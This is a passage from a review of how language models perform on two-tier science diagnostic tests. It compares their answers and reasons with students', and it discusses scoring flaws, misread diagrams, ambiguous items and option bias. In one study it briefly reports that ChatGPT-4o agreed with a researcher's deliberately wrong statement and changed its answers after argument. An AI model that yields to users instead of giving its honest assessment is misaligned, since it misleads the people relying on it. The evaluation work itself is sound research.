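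A model's preferences can raise this figure without any link between the tiers. Suppose a model answers "float" in 60% of runs and "stay suspended" in the rest, and picks option D in 60% and option A in the rest. If the choices are independent, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the pairs are coherent. A researcher can find this baseline for any item by pairing each answer with the reason from a randomly chosen run of the same item. Only coherence above the baseline is evidence that the model's reasons depend on its answers.

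### What the "consistency" levels measure

Werdhiana and colleagues reported a measure they call reasoning consistency. They divided the 25 items into five groups by subject and, within each group, gave one point for every correct answer and one for every correct reason. A respondent with at least 85% of the points is "consistent", one with 60% to 85% is "moderately consistent", and one below 60% is "inconsistent". The researchers took both thresholds from work on the Force Concept Inventory, where 60% marks entry to Newtonian physics and 85% marks mastery.

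These thresholds measure how much physics someone knows, and the calculation never compares a reason with its answer. The group of items on how to picture objects in a liquid has four pairs, worth eight points. Suppose Nadia gets two pairs right and, in the other two, chooses a wrong answer and a wrong reason that supports it. All her reasons fit her answers, but she scores four points out of eight and counts as inconsistent. Omar gets all four answers right but only one reason, and his other three reasons contradict his answers. He scores five points, or 63%, and counts as moderately consistent. A student who applied the same mistaken idea to every question could score zero and would also count as inconsistent.

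Most respondents, human and artificial, fell into the lowest level. This adds little to the average scores, which were below 40% for every group. The published ranges for the levels also overlap for the smallest group of items, which has two pairs and a maximum of four points. The top level runs from 2.4 to 4.0 and the middle level from 2.4 to 3.4, so a respondent with three points belongs to both. The 2.4 in the top level is probably a misprint for 3.4, which is 85% of four.

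For ChatGPT-4o, the levels also depend on how the researchers grouped separate chats into "respondents". Suppose a researcher runs each item of the two-item group ten times, and for each item the model gets both tiers right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. Each spreadsheet row combines one run of each item and counts as one respondent. If the right runs of both items share rows, five respondents get full marks and count as consistent, while five get zero and count as inconsistent. If the same runs are reordered so that each row pairs a right run with a wrong one, all ten respondents get half marks and count as inconsistent.

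A researcher can still measure a model's consistency one item at a time. Coherence is the share of runs in which the reason supports the answer, and stability is the share that give the most common answer-reason pair. A model can be stable without being coherent, for instance if it chooses "sink" and "the density decreases" in all 61 runs.

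## What happened when language models took these tests?

Most of the published results concern models released in 2023 and 2024. When those models got only the answer or only the reason right, it was usually the reason. Teachers built two-tier tests to catch the opposite case, a right answer with a wrong reason. But the evidence is thin, because only three of the studies below used a multi-tier test, each on a single topic. Most of the others judged the explanations models wrote for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

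### ChatGPT-4o on floating and sinking

Werdhiana and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o with 438 students from Palu, Indonesia, of whom 105 were in junior high school, 132 were in senior high school and 201 were in a university physics education course. ChatGPT-4o did worse than the students overall on the answer tier but better on the reason tier and on complete pairs. Its average on the answer tier was the same as that of the Grade 11 students.

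The averages for ChatGPT-4o and for the students were all below 40%, both on each tier and on pairs. Blind guessing would average 20% on each tier and 4% on pairs, so beating these students was not difficult. The students' averages rose with their level of education, as expected if the test measures something that schools teach.

Students generally scored higher on answers than on reasons, while ChatGPT-4o scored higher on reasons. Each mismatch rate is the score on one tier minus the share of pairs with both tiers correct. The students therefore generally produced more false positives (correct answers with wrong reasons) than false negatives (wrong answers with correct reasons), and ChatGPT-4o must have produced more false negatives. ChatGPT-4o gave the same share of correct answers as the Grade 11 students but got both the answer and the reason right more often, so fewer of its correct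 answers came with a wrong reason.

ChatGPT-4o chose reasons well on only a few items. On items 1, 2, 6, 9, 16 and 25, it picked the correct reason at least 85% of the time, well above its answer scores. (Item 6 is the one about making a hollow in a suspended object.) Its average reason score across all 25 items was below 40%, so the other 19 must have averaged less than 26%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The overall advantage of reasons over answers may therefore come largely from these six items.

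ChatGPT-4o scored lower than Grade 11 students on reasons for only five items (12, 14, 20, 22 and 23). Its weakest answers were to two kinds of question. It did very badly on four questions about suspended objects, which involved comparing the densities of three objects, making holes in an object, filling a hollow with air, and placing a suspended object on the bottom. It also did badly on five questions whose options combined several pictures.

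Some of ChatGPT-4o's wrong answers came with reasons that supported them. Item 10 shows an object at rest in water. ChatGPT-4o answered that the object was floating, gave the object's lower density than water as the reason, and described it as partly above the surface. The study counts this as a confusion between floating and being suspended, but the reason supports the answer, and ChatGPT-4o may instead have misread the picture.

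The researchers also questioned ChatGPT-4o about some of its choices. In Item 8, a hollow object is suspended in water, and then someone fills the hollow with air. ChatGPT-4o answered that the object would float because air is less dense than water, and the researchers scored both the answer and the reason as wrong. After some argument, it changed its answer to "sinks" and its reason to an increase in density. In another exchange, the researcher gave it a statement about an air-filled hollow with a deliberate error in the statement, and ChatGPT-4o confirmed it as correct. Because it went along with the researcher both times, these conversations are weak evidence of what led to its original choices.

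The comparison with students also covers only one topic and one city, with two state schools for each school grade and one university course. Werdhiana and colleagues could not tell how well the students had been taught or how hard they tried. ChatGPT-4o did better than these students on reasons, but a well-taught class might have matched it.

### GPT-4 and the Force Concept Inventory

A much larger set of false negatives comes from a test with no reason tier. Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, gave GPT-4 the 30 items of the Force Concept Inventory, 40 times each. They uploaded a picture of each item, asked for an answer and a concise explanation, and judged whether the explanation was correct. Most of the sample replies give the chosen letter first and then explain it, as in a two-tier test.

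GPT-4 gave the correct answer in 686 of the 1,200 chats, or 57%. It got 11 items right all 40 times and four items (6, 7, 12 and 14) wrong all 40 times. It did especially well on Newton's third law, the principle that two objects push on each other with equal force. On one of these items, about a truck colliding with a small car, GPT-4 correctly explained that the forces are equal but the car suffers more damage because it has less mass.

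The researchers found only one false positive. In that question, a woman pushes a box across a rough floor at constant speed and then doubles her push. GPT-4 correctly answered that the box would keep speeding up, but its stated reason was that doubling the force doubles the acceleration. GPT-4 left out friction, which had cancelled the original push, leaving the box with no acceleration to double.

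GPT-4 gave false negatives, which are wrong answers with correct explanations, on 14 of the 30 items. All 40 replies to each of items 7, 12 and 14 were false negatives, as were 38 replies to item 23. Three other items had one each, and the remaining seven had at least eight each. The total is at least 217, or about 18% of all replies and two in five of GPT-4's wrong answers. Hestenes and Halloun reported a rate of under 10% of replies for students. The GPT-4 total is approximate because the study also reports that most of these items had between eight and 30 false negatives, which doesn't fit its description of items with 38 or 40.

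In most of these replies, the chosen path didn't match the explanation. Item 7 shows a steel ball swinging in a circle on a string that breaks. All 40 replies correctly explained that the ball would continue in a straight line, at a tangent to the circle, but chose the wrong path in the drawing. In some replies to item 6, where a ball leaves a curved channel, GPT-4 said the ball would travel straight but picked a visibly curved path. In item 21, it described a rocket's path as curved but picked one that the researchers say is not curved.

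On item 23, the explanation stayed correct while the chosen option varied. The 38 wrong answers were spread over all four wrong options, with 22 for A, five for C, eight for D and three for E. A student who understood the physics but could not read the drawing might answer similarly.

GPT-4 also made physics errors, which produced pairs in which a wrong explanation supported a wrong answer. In several replies it wrote that a moving ball carries a force in its direction of motion, or that the force of a racquet's hit keeps acting on a tennis ball in flight. This is the old impetus theory, which many students also hold. It wrote in one reply that friction grows with speed until it balances the push, and in five replies to item 11 that a frictionless surface exerts no upward force on an object resting on it.

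A human reader judged whether each explanation was correct, and this matters most for the rarest outcome, a false positive, where a correct answer comes with an incorrect explanation. An explanation that names the right law and leads to the right answer will usually look acceptable, so a strict reader might find more than one false positive among the 686 correct answers. GPT-4's training data may also have included this widely used test and sample explanations, which could raise both the answer score and the apparent quality of the reasons.

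### Three chatbots on heat, and one on how cells get energy

Mismatches were less common on the four-tier test that Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş gave to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bard in November 2023. The table shows how many of the 20 items had each outcome on the first test and on the second, which came after the corrective texts.

| Outcome | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5, then 10 | 18, then 18 | 10, then 11 |
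| False positive | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 2 |
| False negative | 3, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 2, then 1 |
| Misconception | 2, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| Lack of knowledge | 10, then 9 | 1, then 1 | 7, then 6 |

On the first test, ChatGPT-4 got 90% of the pairs right, Bard 50% and ChatGPT-3.5 25%. According to the article's text, 15% of ChatGPT-3.5's first replies were false positives (right answers with wrong reasons), but the item-by-item results list no false positives and three false negatives (wrong answers with right reasons). The counts above follow the item-by-item results.

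On the first test, the three chatbots together had five false negatives and one false positive. The bottom row may include more mismatches, because a half-right pair counts as lack of knowledge when its wrong half is not a misconception on the researchers' list. ChatGPT-3.5 had ten pairs in that category on the first test, so its true number of false negatives could be from 3 to 13.

Some of the change between the two tests may be chance. Bard gained only one correct pair, but seven of its 20 items changed category. Three became correct, two that had been correct became wrong, and two moved from one kind of error to another. ChatGPT-3.5's results are more suggestive of real improvement, because five items became correct and none of the five that were already correct became wrong, though the corrective texts may not be the cause. ChatGPT-4's 20 items all stayed in the same categories.

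Many of the failures were confident wrong answers with reasons that supported them. One item asks what must be the same for different amounts of cheese, olives, eggs and apples after a long time in a refrigerator. The correct answer is their final temperature. ChatGPT-3.5 chose internal energy, the total energy of the particles in each food, explained that the foods' internal energies "reach equilibrium", and rated itself completely certain. This response still counts as lack of knowledge, because confusing heat with internal energy is not one of the seven misconceptions the test covers.

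Bard also chose internal energy, but its explanation was much longer. It started from the law that the total energy of an isolated system stays constant. According to the explanation, the foods lose potential energy as they cool, so their internal energy must rise to compensate and end up equal. But Bard had just defined internal energy as a sum that includes potential energy, so the argument contradicts itself. It also treats the foods as isolated from their surroundings, even though they are cooling in a refrigerator. The last line does support the chosen answer, so a marker who checked only for that would accept the explanation.

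In follow-up interviews, ChatGPT-3.5 defined heat, temperature and internal energy correctly, and Bard's definitions were mostly right, but both failed to apply them to the refrigerator. ChatGPT-4 had similar trouble with its one persistent misconception. In that question, two sandwiches of different kinds come out of a toaster at the same temperature and give off the same amount of heat, so their internal energies must fall by the same amount. ChatGPT-4 said that their internal energies were equal because their temperatures were. It accepted a correction but could not use it to answer the question.

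The 2024 three-tier study of ChatGPT-3.5 found no mismatches between answers and reasons. ChatGPT-3.5 answered all five questions about cell metabolism incorrectly and defended every answer when asked why. For example, it said that oxidative phosphorylation (the process by which cells make much of their usable energy) does not occur in anaerobic respiration because it needs oxygen. This reason supports the answer but is false, since some microbes carry out the process with other substances in place of oxygen. When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT-3.5 withdrew three of its answers, correcting two fully and one partly.

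ChatGPT-3.5 answered all five questions wrong, which shows that it could make these errors. But the researchers had chosen questions on which students commonly hold misconceptions, and they asked each one only once, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the model made these errors or how it would have done on an ordinary biology test.

### Tests of newer models

There appear to be no published two-tier results for current models. The closest substitutes are studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models had to give an answer and an explanation, but even the newest models tested now have successors.

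Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, come closest. Their test has 21 items on how motion looks to moving observers. It had not appeared online, so the models could not have memorised it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave each item 30 times to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models had to describe the picture and work through the physics before giving a letter, which reverses the order of a two-tier test.

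Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because both Gemini models used hidden reasoning, while the researchers switched it off in GPT-5.2 to control the temperature setting. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 reached 85 to 86%. In the journal version, Tufino and colleagues treat comparisons between the models as descriptive only.

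The researchers checked every reply, whether its answer was right or wrong, on three points: whether it described the picture accurately, whether its physics was correct, and whether the chosen answer followed from the explanation. Most errors came from misreading the picture. In item 4, Roberto sits on a bridge and watches Alice pass by on a boat while a drone flies straight across the river. The drone moves faster from Alice's point of view than from Roberto's, because to her it also moves backwards. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. It described the drone as flying partly along the river, then applied correct physics to that wrong description. About 85% of students got this item right.

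Whether such a reply is a mismatch depends on what counts as the reason. If the reason is only the physics, the reply has a correct reason and a wrong answer, and Aldazharova and colleagues counted similar replies from GPT-4 as false negatives. If the reason includes the description of the picture, the reason is wrong and leads to the wrong answer, so the two agree. The second reading would reduce the large number of false negatives on the Force Concept Inventory.

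The number of false positives also depends on the definition. The researchers describe two on item 2 and one on item 16, all from GPT-5.2. Item 16 asks about the slope of the water surface in a container sliding down a rough incline. GPT-5.2 answered it correctly in only one of 30 runs, and that run was the false positive. Its reasoning implied that the water would tilt more steeply than the incline, which is impossible, but it misread the picture in a way that led it to the right option. On item 15, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 25, but both answered correctly every time because the misreading affected only one of the wrong options. Those 48 replies would also count as false positives if a faulty description were enough.

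Models rarely chose an answer that clearly conflicted with their reasoning. Most of these conflicts came from GPT-5.2 on item 17, about a pendulum in free fall. In 12 runs it argued, wrongly, that the bob would move in a straight line, but then chose "parabolic motion" as "the closest description", which was also wrong. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 answered this item correctly every time. Its accuracy on the drone item stayed near zero, so more reasoning did not help when the model had misread the picture.

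When a model failed an item, it tended to repeat one wrong option, while students' errors were more spread out. That option was often one that few students chose. This makes it risky to interpret a model's wrong choice as a sign of the student misconception that the option was written to detect.

These results come from one topic and from a test with many hand-drawn pictures. Three of the researchers had helped develop the test. The coding also reduces each point to yes or no. The study can no longer be repeated exactly, because in March 2026 Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro that it used.

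False positives look far more common in a study that covered more models and used no human markers. In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, Zhang and Nguyen tested 21 models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4. They used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 500 questions about cloud services from Amazon Web Services, where both researchers work. A model got full credit only if it chose the right answer and correctly explained why that option was right and the others were wrong.

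Requiring a good explanation lowered every model's score. On GPQA the drop ranged from about 10 percentage points, for a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, to 26 points, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On the cloud questions it ranged from 9 to 45 points. This drop is the model's false-positive rate. In one false positive, a model worked out the wrong product of a chemical reaction but still counted the right number of oxygen atoms. In others, a model's calculation gave a number that was not among the options, and the model picked the nearest one.

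The scoring rule explains part of the contrast with the physics studies. On a two-tier test, a respondent only has to give the reason for the chosen answer. In Zhang and Nguyen's study, an explanation could fail because it did not properly rule out another option, even if the model's reasons for its own choice were sound. Zhang and Nguyen also scored explanations only for questions that a model had answered correctly, so they could not detect false negatives or determine which kind of mismatch is more common.

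A language model marked each explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation three times and taking the majority verdict. For GPQA the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the models under test and had one of the smallest drops. A judge may favour explanations that resemble its own, so the size of each model's drop is less certain than the finding that every model's score dropped. Adding five worked examples with reasoning to the prompt narrowed the gap on GPQA from 26 to 20 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but widened it from 14 to 20 points for Mistral Small, a smaller model.

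Studies that collect only answers can still show where models and students differ. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots on a 22-item chemistry test. The chatbots were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an older model from each company. Each chatbot took the whole test 20 times. Students got 71% right on average and chatbots 76%, but the gaps on some items were much larger. Students scored 48% on item 17 and chatbots 98%, while on item 22 students scored 66% and chatbots 24%.

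Differential item functioning analysis finds questions that are unusually hard or easy for one group after allowing for overall ability. One version flagged ten of the 22 items, four favouring the chatbots and six favouring the students. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so nobody knows whether sound or faulty chemical reasoning accompanied the chatbots' 24% on item 22. They also pooled old and new models, whose overall scores fell into two clusters, so the percentages don't describe any single chatbot.

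### The studies side by side

| Study | Model | Items | Runs per item | Form of reason | Direction of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werdhiana and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 25, two-tier | 61 | Picked from a list, then explained | More false negatives; students generally the reverse |
| Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş | ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard | 20, four-tier | 1 before and 1 after corrective texts | Written | First test: 5 false negatives, 1 false positive |
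| Three-tier study of 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5, three-tier | 1 | Written | None; both halves of every pair wrong |
| Aldazharova and colleagues | GPT-4 | 30, single-tier | 40 | Written, usually after the letter | At least 217 false negatives, 1 false positive |
| Tufino and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 21, single-tier | 30 | Written before the letter | Depends on whether misreading a picture counts as a wrong reason |
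| Zhang and Nguyen | 21 models, up to Claude Sonnet 4 | 448 and 500, single-tier | 1 | Written, marked by a model | False positives only, by design |
| Zeinfeld and colleagues | Six chatbots, up to GPT-5.2 | 22, single-tier | 20 | None | Not measured |

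## Could the reason question be easier, or the item faulty?

When ChatGPT-4o chose the right reason after a wrong answer, it seemed to know the physics but apply it incorrectly. But the test can produce the same result if the reason question is easier than the answer question, the model misreads a picture, the wording allows several answers, or the options make the right reason obvious. A researcher can check for each of these by changing one feature of the item and testing the model again.

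### Stating a principle and applying it

Werdhiana and colleagues argue that ChatGPT-4o scored higher on the reason tier because that tier mostly concerns theory, which is easy to find online, while the answer tier presents real cases, which websites do not always describe. A model trained on internet text should therefore do better on the reasons. They inferred this explanation from the same scores it is meant to explain and did not test it.

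The printed items only partly fit this account. In item 6, about making a hollow in a suspended object, the correct reason is that the density decreases, which is a fact about this object more than a textbook principle. The reason tier may still be easier, because the reason is an intermediate step toward the answer. A model can pick the reason once it works out that removing material lowers the object's average density, but to pick the answer it must also work out that the object will rise all the way to the surface, which rules out "almost float".

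The students generally did better on the answers than on the reasons, so the reason tier isn't easier for everyone. A student may have watched hollow things float without thinking about average density, whereas a language model has learned about floating largely from written explanations. This is speculative, but the researchers' account predicts this pattern.

Better evidence comes from outside science teaching. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use concepts they define correctly.

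Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and will reveal the mistake when defining the word. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every common misunderstanding. The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. In its notation, f is a person's way of sorting examples into valid and invalid ones, f\* is the correct way, and S is a keystone if anyone whose f agrees with f\* on S must agree with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f\* on S but not everywhere. This can happen if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. Two-tier tests can have the same problem, because their wrong options come from students' ideas.

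The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, to produce an example that met certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing is wrong half the time, so about 28% of the models' answers were wrong. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words did not rhyme.

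Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before replying, rarely did. But DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks, so its consistency did not guarantee that it could apply the concepts.

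One objection is that a single correct definition proves little, even for a person. A teacher may want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it. The researchers therefore ran a simulation that counted a concept only if the model had also classified several examples correctly. Performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. Another objection is that people might find the tasks hard too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Scores from people who had given correct definitions would have been a stronger reply. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the gap exists because anyone would find it harder to use a concept than to define it.

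The gap has persisted in newer models. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5) 400 public puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). To solve an ARC puzzle, a model looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each model also had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%.

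Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues report a baseline of this kind for comparison. They also found that the models frequently contradicted their own rule even when they had written a correct program for it, which is more relevant to two-tier tests. Some of these contradictions may be due to chance, since results varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles passed in both. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort.

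These studies make Werdhiana and colleagues' explanation plausible, but they don't show that it accounts for the static-fluid scores, because choosing one of five ready-made statements is a different task from writing a definition or a program.

A researcher can test whether the reason question is easier by asking it alone. In item 6, that question asks for the statement that matches the first choice, so it needs rewording. The researcher can describe an object suspended in water, say that someone makes a hollow in it, and ask which of the five statements is true. If the model picks the density option about as often in a fresh conversation as it did after answering, the reason question is easier for it than the answer question. If it does much worse, something in the original conversation was helping, possibly its own first answer. The researcher can also supply the reason and ask for the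 answer. A model that is told the density has fallen below that of water and still says "almost float" is failing to get from density to floating, or is misreading the options.

### Misread pictures

A model can also apply sound physics to a picture it has misread. On a two-tier test, this produces a wrong answer with a right reason only if the answer depends on the picture and the reason does not. When ChatGPT-4o apparently misread the picture in item 10, its answer and its reason both followed from the misreading, so both were wrong.

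Pictures probably explain some of ChatGPT-4o's low answer scores on the static-fluid test, but not the largest gaps between its answers and its reasons. It did very badly on the answer tiers of items 3, 4, 21, 22 and 23, where each option combines several pictures. None of these five is among the six items on which it chose the correct reason at least 85% of the time. On items 22 and 23, its reasons were also worse than the Grade 11 students'. The six items may also contain pictures, though, so they would need a separate check.

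Early chatbots had trouble reading graphs. In *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2024) gave eight chatbots a 26-item test on graphs of motion, running each item 30 times. The chatbots generally did better on items that relied on language than on items that required reading a graph. In earlier work on ChatGPT-4, they had found that errors in reading graphs severely lowered its score, and that its reasoning in words was better but still unreliable.

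GPT-4o did worst on the four-tier optics test, which covers mirrors and lenses, among the English-language tests given by Kortemeyer and colleagues. It got 27% right, compared with an average of 71% across all the English tests. The test has many ray diagrams, which may explain part of the low score. But undergraduates also find the test hard, with a published average of only 18%.

More reasoning helps newer models with some of these errors. Tufino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off and then at two higher levels. The table shows how often it answered each of three items correctly.

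| Item | Main error with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| 15, liquid on a frictionless slope | Reading the picture | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| 4, drone crossing a river | Reading the picture | 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Reasoning corrected most of the physics errors on item 21 and, at the highest level, most of the errors on item 15. It made almost no difference on the drone item. The researchers classified errors by what the model wrote. They use "visual error" to mean that the written description is wrong, and they make no claim about what went wrong inside the model.

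Models released since then still misread some images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on counting objects, following paths and spotting differences between images. The models missed a larger share of the objects as scenes became more crowded. They usually went wrong within the first two steps of a path, and no model completed one without an error. When they could not make out a small difference, they tended to answer that the images were the same. These tasks are much harder than seeing whether an object touches the bottom of a container, so the results don't show that these models would fail the static-fluid pictures. But a model that scores well on written questions may still misread a drawing.

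The researcher can replace the picture with words to check whether it caused the mismatch. For an object suspended below the surface, the description could say that the object's top is under the water and its bottom is above the floor of the container. It should not say "suspended", because that may be the answer. For the drone item, it could say that the drone flies at right angles to the river. Someone who has not seen the answer key should write the descriptions, and the researcher should run each item with the picture alone, with the words alone, and with both. If the answer score rises sharply when the words are present and the reason score stays about the same, the picture caused the mismatch.

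### An item that leaves out a necessary fact

Item 8 of the static-fluid test has no picture in the published exchange, but its wording causes a different problem. A hollow object can stay suspended in water, and the test-taker must say what it will do if the hollow part "is filled with air". The options are that it will stay suspended, sink, float or almost float, or that the result cannot be determined. The reasons offered are that the density increases, the density decreases, the lifting force increases, the air lifts the object, or air is less dense than water.

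ChatGPT-4o chose "float" and the last reason. Werdhiana and colleagues treat its later switch to "sinks" and "density increases" as a correction, which implies that these are the keyed choices. Whether those choices are right depends on what was in the hollow before.

Suppose the object has an outer volume of one litre, half of it hollow. To stay suspended in water, it must have a mass of about 1,000 grams, including the contents of the hollow. Half a litre of air at ordinary pressure has a mass of about 0.6 grams, and half a litre of water about 500 grams.

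| What the hollow held before | Mass after filling with air | Correct answer | Reason on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a vacuum) | 1,000.6 g | Sink | Density increases |
| Air at ordinary pressure | 1,000 g | Stay suspended | None fits |
| Water | About 500 g | Float | Density decreases |
| Not stated | Unknown | Cannot be determined | None fits |

The keyed pair is correct if the hollow held a vacuum. Filling it with air then raises the object's density by only 0.06%, but that is enough to sink an object exactly balanced in the water. Most hollow objects already contain air, though, and filling one with air at the same pressure changes nothing. Because the question doesn't say what the hollow contained, "cannot be determined" is also a reasonable answer.

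ChatGPT-4o's choices make sense if the air replaces water. It explained that the air reduces the object's overall density, which is correct in that case. The reason it chose, that air is less dense than water, is true and explains why the density falls, although "density decreases" is a more direct reason. The researchers later gave it the statement that filling a sinking hollow object with air makes it less inclined to sink. They intended the statement to be wrong, but it is also true if air replaces water. When ChatGPT-4o agreed with it, it may have been correctly judging a situation the researchers did not have in mind.

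In this exchange the model was marked wrong on both tiers, but the same ambiguity could produce a right reason after a wrong answer. A model that assumes the hollow already contains air will answer "stay suspended", and none of the reasons offered will fit that answer. If it then picks "density increases", because extra air would add mass, it will be marked right on the reason and wrong on the answer.

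A tester can check this by writing three versions of the item, in which the sealed hollow contains a vacuum, air or water before someone fills it with air at ordinary pressure. Each version also needs another reason option, that the density stays the same. A model that answers "sink", "stay suspended" and "float" respectively applies the physics correctly, and its original answer only shows which case it assumed. A model that answers "float" every time is misapplying the principle that light things float.

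The English translation of Tufino and colleagues' first item used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, for an Italian phrase that means "attached to the body". GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer in 97% of runs, although 87% of students got the item right. After the researchers replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models scored 100% with either wording, so an unclear item can make one model look much weaker than another.

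Faults like these are common in tests for language models. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) list wrong answer keys, questions with several correct options, ambiguous wording and missing context. They recommend the rubrics that educators use to check their own questions. Someone checking item 8 for missing context would probably have asked what was in the hollow.

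### Clues in the options and familiar items

Even when an item is clear, the way its options are written or arranged can make the right reason easier to choose. According to research reviewed by Balepur and colleagues, a model's choice may change when someone reorders the options, relabels them or rephrases the question. Some models choose particular positions or letters more often. Others may work out the right option but fail to match it to its letter, which would produce a wrong answer followed by a good explanation. This mismatch is an unlikely cause of ChatGPT-4o's mistakes in the published static-fluid exchanges, because the model wrote out the text of each option as well as the letter. It is harder to rule out for GPT-4's answers to the Force Concept Inventory, where the options for several items are lettered paths in a drawing.

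A model that repeats the same wrong option may be repeating a mistake about the science or favouring that option's position in the list. Kortemeyer and colleagues found that when GPT-4o got an item wrong in all three runs, it chose the same wrong option every time in 53% of cases. Random choices among four wrong options would agree in about 6%. Errors also carried over between languages. When all three English replies to an item were wrong, only 18% of the replies in other languages were right, compared with 82% when all three English replies were right. This suggests that something about the items caused the errors. But a translated item usually keeps the same picture and order of options, so the cause could be the picture, the order or the physics.

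Shuffling the options helps show whether a model chooses by position or by content. With five options, a researcher can use five orders that put each option in each position once, and run each order 12 times, for 60 runs in total. A model that always picks the second position will then be right in 20% of runs, whichever option is correct, while a model that chooses by content will pick the same statement wherever it appears. The researcher should shuffle each tier separately, because a preference for one position may help in one tier and hurt in the other.

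Wording can also give an answer away. Balepur and colleagues report that models sometimes do better than guessing when they see only the options. In item 6, only one reason mentions density, a word that appears in almost every explanation of floating. A model could choose that reason by association, without considering what the hollow does. This would raise the reason score but not the answer score.

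A researcher can test for this by showing the model the reasons without the question. A stronger test is what Balepur and colleagues call a contrast set, which keeps the same options but changes the question so that a different one is correct. For item 6, the new question could say that someone squeezes the suspended object to a smaller size without removing material. The correct reason would then be that the volume decreases. "The density decreases" would be false, so a model that still chose it would be responding to the word "density".

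The items may also have been in the model's training data. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of the test questions in RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, were in GPT-3's training data. Kortemeyer and colleagues note that the answer keys to physics tests usually appear separately from the questions, which makes it harder for a model to learn which answer belongs to which question. Training on the items would explain a gap between the tiers only if it helped more with the reasons than with the answers. That could happen if the training text contains many explanations of floating but few descriptions of the particular cases in the test.

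Newly written items remove this advantage, but they must be as hard as the old ones. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new grid puzzles, and the models passed all five tests on 1% to 8% of them, compared with 21% to 58% of the public ones. Developers had reportedly trained at least one of the models on the public puzzles. But the researchers judged the new puzzles to be harder, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of training. For a two-tier test, it would be better to write a second version of each item, with a different object and wording but the same physics, and have students take both. If students find the two versions equally hard but the model does much worse on the new one, the model was probably relying on the familiar text.

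Balepur and colleagues go further and propose changing the format, either by removing the options so that the model has to write a short answer, or by keeping them and asking the model to explain its choice. An explanation can reveal a gap in understanding behind a right answer, and it can earn partial credit when a question has more than one defensible answer. They also argue that explaining is closer to what people use chatbots for. By their estimate, users ask ChatGPT to evaluate or compare things in only about 7% of the queries in one collection of conversations, while 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 are multiple-choice. In one of their examples, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are forms of. It wrongly picks "fuel", but then correctly explains that all three are forms of energy.

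They make this case by argument and by analogy with education, and they acknowledge that explanations are harder to mark. Item 8 supports them on one point, because ChatGPT-4o's explanation suggests which situation it had assumed, while its choice of "float" does not. Written explanations can therefore help a researcher find faulty items as well as faulty reasoning.

### Scoring the reason with the correct answer supplied

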